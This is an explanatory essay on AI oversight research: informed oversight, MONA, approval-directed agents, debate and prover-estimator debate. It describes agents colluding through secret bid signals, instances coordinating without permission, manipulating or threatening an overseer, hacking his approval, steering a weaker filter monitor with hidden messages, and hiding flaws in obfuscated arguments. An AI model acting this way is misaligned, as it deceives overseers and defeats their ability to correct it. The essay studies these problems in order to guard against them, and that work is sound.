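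They also provide little evidence about cooperation between separate agents. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had the higher spending limit in half of the auctions, so both could have gained by taking turns to win for a penny. The researchers expected the agents to learn this under ordinary reinforcement learning but not under MONA. With ordinary training, the agents tried secret signals, such as opening with 0.0001 if their limit was high and 0.01 if it was low. But they never settled on a scheme, and under both methods the agents ended up bidding to their limits. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

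Instances might also cooperate for reasons unrelated to these rewards. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how a model will behave, since the model may have acquired a "character" that leads it to cheat anyway. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that many instances of OpenAI's agents had coordinated without permission.

### What the copy knows and Hugh doesn't

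Hugh can mark down a dishonest reply only if he can tell that it is dishonest. An agent may know something relevant that the person rating it does not, which is called the informed oversight problem. In Christiano's example of the diamond and the two boxes, suppose the agent saw someone put the diamond in the left box, but Hugh doesn't know where it is. He would rate both choices equally, so his approval gives the agent no reason to choose the left box. If he asked where the diamond was and the agent replied that nobody could know, he might give that reply full marks.

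Consulting an equally able copy closes part of this gap. If the agent knows from its training that two drugs interact badly, a copy knows it too. But the copy lacks whatever the first instance saw or worked out while producing its answer. Suppose Hugh asks for an original story, and an instance takes one from an enormous archive and changes the names. A copy that sees only the finished story might have to search the whole archive to find the source, which is far more work than plagiarizing it.

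An agent can know things that no realistic number of its copies could work out. The comments on *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* discuss one-way functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Cryptographers believe that multiplying two large prime numbers is one. An agent that multiplies two such primes knows the factors of the product, but a million copies given only the product may never find them.

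Hugh could require the first instance to give its notes to the copy. Complete notes would expose the stolen story at once. But the instance decides what to write, and Hugh may be no better at noticing an omission in the notes than in the reply.

The entropy post proposes a different solution. Hugh may give many replies the same high rating, which leaves the agent free to pick a bad one. The post would give the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, so that it varies among all the highly rated replies instead of settling on one. If 99 out of 100 such replies were sound, the agent would give the bad one about 1% of the time.

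A commenter objected that the bad replies may far outnumber the good ones. There may be very few ways to write a sound plan but many ways to write one with a single subtle mistake, because the rest of the plan can vary freely. With ten sound plans and 990 flawed ones, the bonus would lead the agent to a flawed plan 99% of the time. The proposer agreed that the method helps only if most of the highly rated replies are good, and that even a refined version would fail for one-way functions.

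### A critic and an abandoned filter

In Christiano's two-learner design, learner B earns reward by exposing faults in learner A's proposals. In the hospital example, B would have a reason to look for the problem with restored bookings and tell the operator. But B's reward depends on her judgement, so if she can't tell a true accusation from a plausible false one, both earn B the same score. B also can't report a problem that only A has the information to see.

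Christiano thought the operator could recover from some kinds of manipulation but not others. If A deceives her, B or another agent can rebut the deception. If A threatens her, or breaks into her computer and enters its own approval, she may never hear B's objection. She would be somewhat prepared, since people would have dealt with many slightly weaker AI systems before anyone used A. Christiano didn't know whether this would be enough once the systems became much more intelligent than their users.

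Christiano's "watchdog" was a filter, C, slightly less intelligent than A and B, which screened their output. He abandoned it when he realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with C. A carefully worded message from A could lead C to behave in ways it would never have come up with alone. C's limited intelligence would then be no reassurance, and B might as well do the screening. The frozen model in the loan experiment had a similar weakness. It was never given the applicants' nationalities, but its decisions depended on them once the rewriting model had learned which tone to use.

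Saved copies can help the operator catch evasive answers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges, in which a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early and later give it whatever meaning was most convenient. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. Its opponent can question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. The debater must therefore work out the details in advance or risk having its copy contradict it. Hugh could question saved copies of his advisers in the same way, though he would learn nothing if every copy told the same lie.

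### Replies that change the reader

Discarding the proposals that the operator scores doesn't protect her from manipulative advice, because she has to read them to score them. Hugh also has to read a reply before he can rate it, and a manipulative reply affects him while he reads.

Steven Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* restates a way Abram Demski suggested to understand what approval-directed agents might do about this. Suppose a machine contains a formula for measuring success and tries to make the formula's output as high as possible. It can do this by rewriting the formula. But if the machine uses its present formula to judge every plan, including the plan to rewrite the formula, rewriting will usually get a low score.

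Demski applies the same idea to a human evaluator, Hugh. A machine that wants the highest possible rating from Hugh in the future has a reason to brainwash him, but one that judges its plans by what Hugh thinks now would reject that plan, because Hugh doesn't want to be brainwashed.

Byrnes thinks that people sometimes work like the second machine. He imagines Alex, who admires a man for whom honesty is important. Alex would love this man's praise and could get it by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines how the man would feel about it and finds the plan distasteful. Alex judges the plan by how he feels about it now rather than by the approval it would earn later.

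Christiano's rule doesn't make clear whether the copy should predict what Hugh would think of the plan to send him a reply or how he would rate the reply after reading it. Training provides examples only of ratings he gives after reading. If a reply manipulates Hugh into giving it a 1, the agent learns from that 1. Hugh could ask another copy to describe the reply before he read it, but he would then have to trust the description.

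The agent also needs to judge far more plans than Hugh could look at. Byrnes estimates that a useful amount of AI work would require billions or trillions of such judgements, so a learned imitation of Hugh would have to make them. The agent might then find plans that the imitation likes and Hugh would hate. A commenter worried that no feedback would correct an imagined person's approval if it differed from what was good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was only trying to understand one piece of the problem.

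Training each step separately doesn't stop this kind of manipulation either. Filan asked Lindner about an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and an overseer rates it by imagining the rest. The book would turn into propaganda for AI, but the overseer imagines a bestseller and approves. The AI earns its reward before it has written any propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves an agent with an incentive to manipulate whoever provides the approval. Lindner thinks that, in general, the strategies an agent is likely to stumble on would look worse to people than plans they understand.

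Christiano also considered the possibility that an agent predicting Hugh's ratings might suspect it is in a simulation, where the person giving the ratings wants something quite different from the real Hugh. It might then answer to please that person. He thought it far from clear that real systems would do this.

His most promising response to both problems was to make the agent approval-directed on the inside, so that Hugh's approval would govern how the agent thinks as well as what it does. An agent can't find a security flaw that would give it a perfect rating without searching for one. Hugh would disapprove of that search, so an agent that thought only in ways he approved of wouldn't begin it. Such an agent might still make mistakes about what Hugh wants, but it wouldn't look for errors in his ratings.

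Common training methods, such as trial and error, reinforce whatever produces high-scoring behaviour, so they can favour a search for rating errors whether or not Hugh would approve of it. To disapprove of the search, he would have to see it and recognise its purpose, which again requires informed oversight, this time of the agent's thoughts. Christiano left open how to train such an agent and how to analyse a system made of approval-directed parts.

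He has also argued that corrigible agents tend to stay corrigible. Roughly, a corrigible agent keeps its overseer informed and helps him correct it. Hugh wants to be able to correct his agent, so an agent that tries to do what he wants will help him find its remaining faults. If it helps build a successor, it will try to make that agent corrigible too. An agent that starts out roughly right could therefore improve.

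A copy that wants to help Hugh, the overseer, will report the agent's faults only if it can recognise them as things he would want to correct. Suppose the agent has learned that Hugh wants to feel well informed, when he really wants to be well informed. It would give him reassuring summaries and train its successors to do the same, and its copy would see no fault to report. Hugh might eventually notice the problem himself, but the agent's wish to help wouldn't make him notice any sooner.

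### Flaws that nobody can find

Hugh can reach a false conclusion even if the copies answering his smaller questions are all honest, because whoever split the original question may have done so deceptively. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a mistake, and nobody, including the debater, knows where it is.

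Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims: no prime factor is smaller than some number X, and none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but he would have to factor the number to say reliably which one. If he picks one anyway, his opponent can split it again. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring.

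They were more worried about physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every problem they were studying. The dishonest debater starts with a smaller claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that this claim supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, either he is defending something true or he has collected enough believable but false assumptions to support almost anything.

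Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two of them had about 30 steps when less than half written out. At individual steps, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Suppose Hugh receives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. If he checks ten at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Even if he asks a copy about the false step, the copy may honestly reply that the step is probably true. Some steps, unlike the lines of a formal proof, are very hard for a copy to check, such as the claim that a 617-digit number has no factor smaller than X.

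Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument of this kind only if checking steps at random would uncover a flaw in it. Either the argument must be small enough to search, or its conclusion must fail only when the argument contains many mistakes. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified this way, and that this may seriously limit both debate and amplification.

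### Putting a probability on each part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, puts a probability on each part. The prover then chooses a part whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that part further. They repeat this until they reach a question that a human can judge. The prover gains when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same amount.

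Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true while remaining sure that the whole claim is false. The part the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten smaller parts again, the error shrinks to about one point. So the prover gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

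This could help in Christiano's two-learner design, where B must challenge a proposal or stay silent. An estimator in B's place could express doubt about the booking software without knowing about restored bookings. A would then have to show that the doubt was unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the rewards. Suppose that the prover can split the question d times, and let ρ measure how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the parts. If the conditions below hold, an honest prover earns an average of at least

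1/ρ^(d+1)

on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps its average reward to at most

(the proportion of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one could, provided η is small enough.

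The prover benefits from honesty in this way only if it can answer every question it splits off and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each part has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug indicate that it works, and the claim is that most do. Mistakes would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If the prover splits a 1,000-line proof into its lines, a mistake in any one of them could overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000.

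An honest prover may lose if it can't find a stable way to split a true claim. Hugh would then turn down some good proposals, but a dishonest prover still couldn't win on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check any mathematical parts of an argument as formal proofs, leaving this kind of debate for less exact claims.

The assumptions are demanding. If ρ is 4 and the prover splits the question three times, a guarantee of more than 90% correct answers requires each condition to hold on all but about one question in 12,800. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This is 512 for three parts but about a billion for ten. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from how an earlier version had defined stability.)

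The results hold on average, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. They also assume that the human answers the final questions correctly. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its method for constructing one requires the true answers, which nobody has for the questions Hugh most needs help with. In practice, training would have to find the estimator without those answers.
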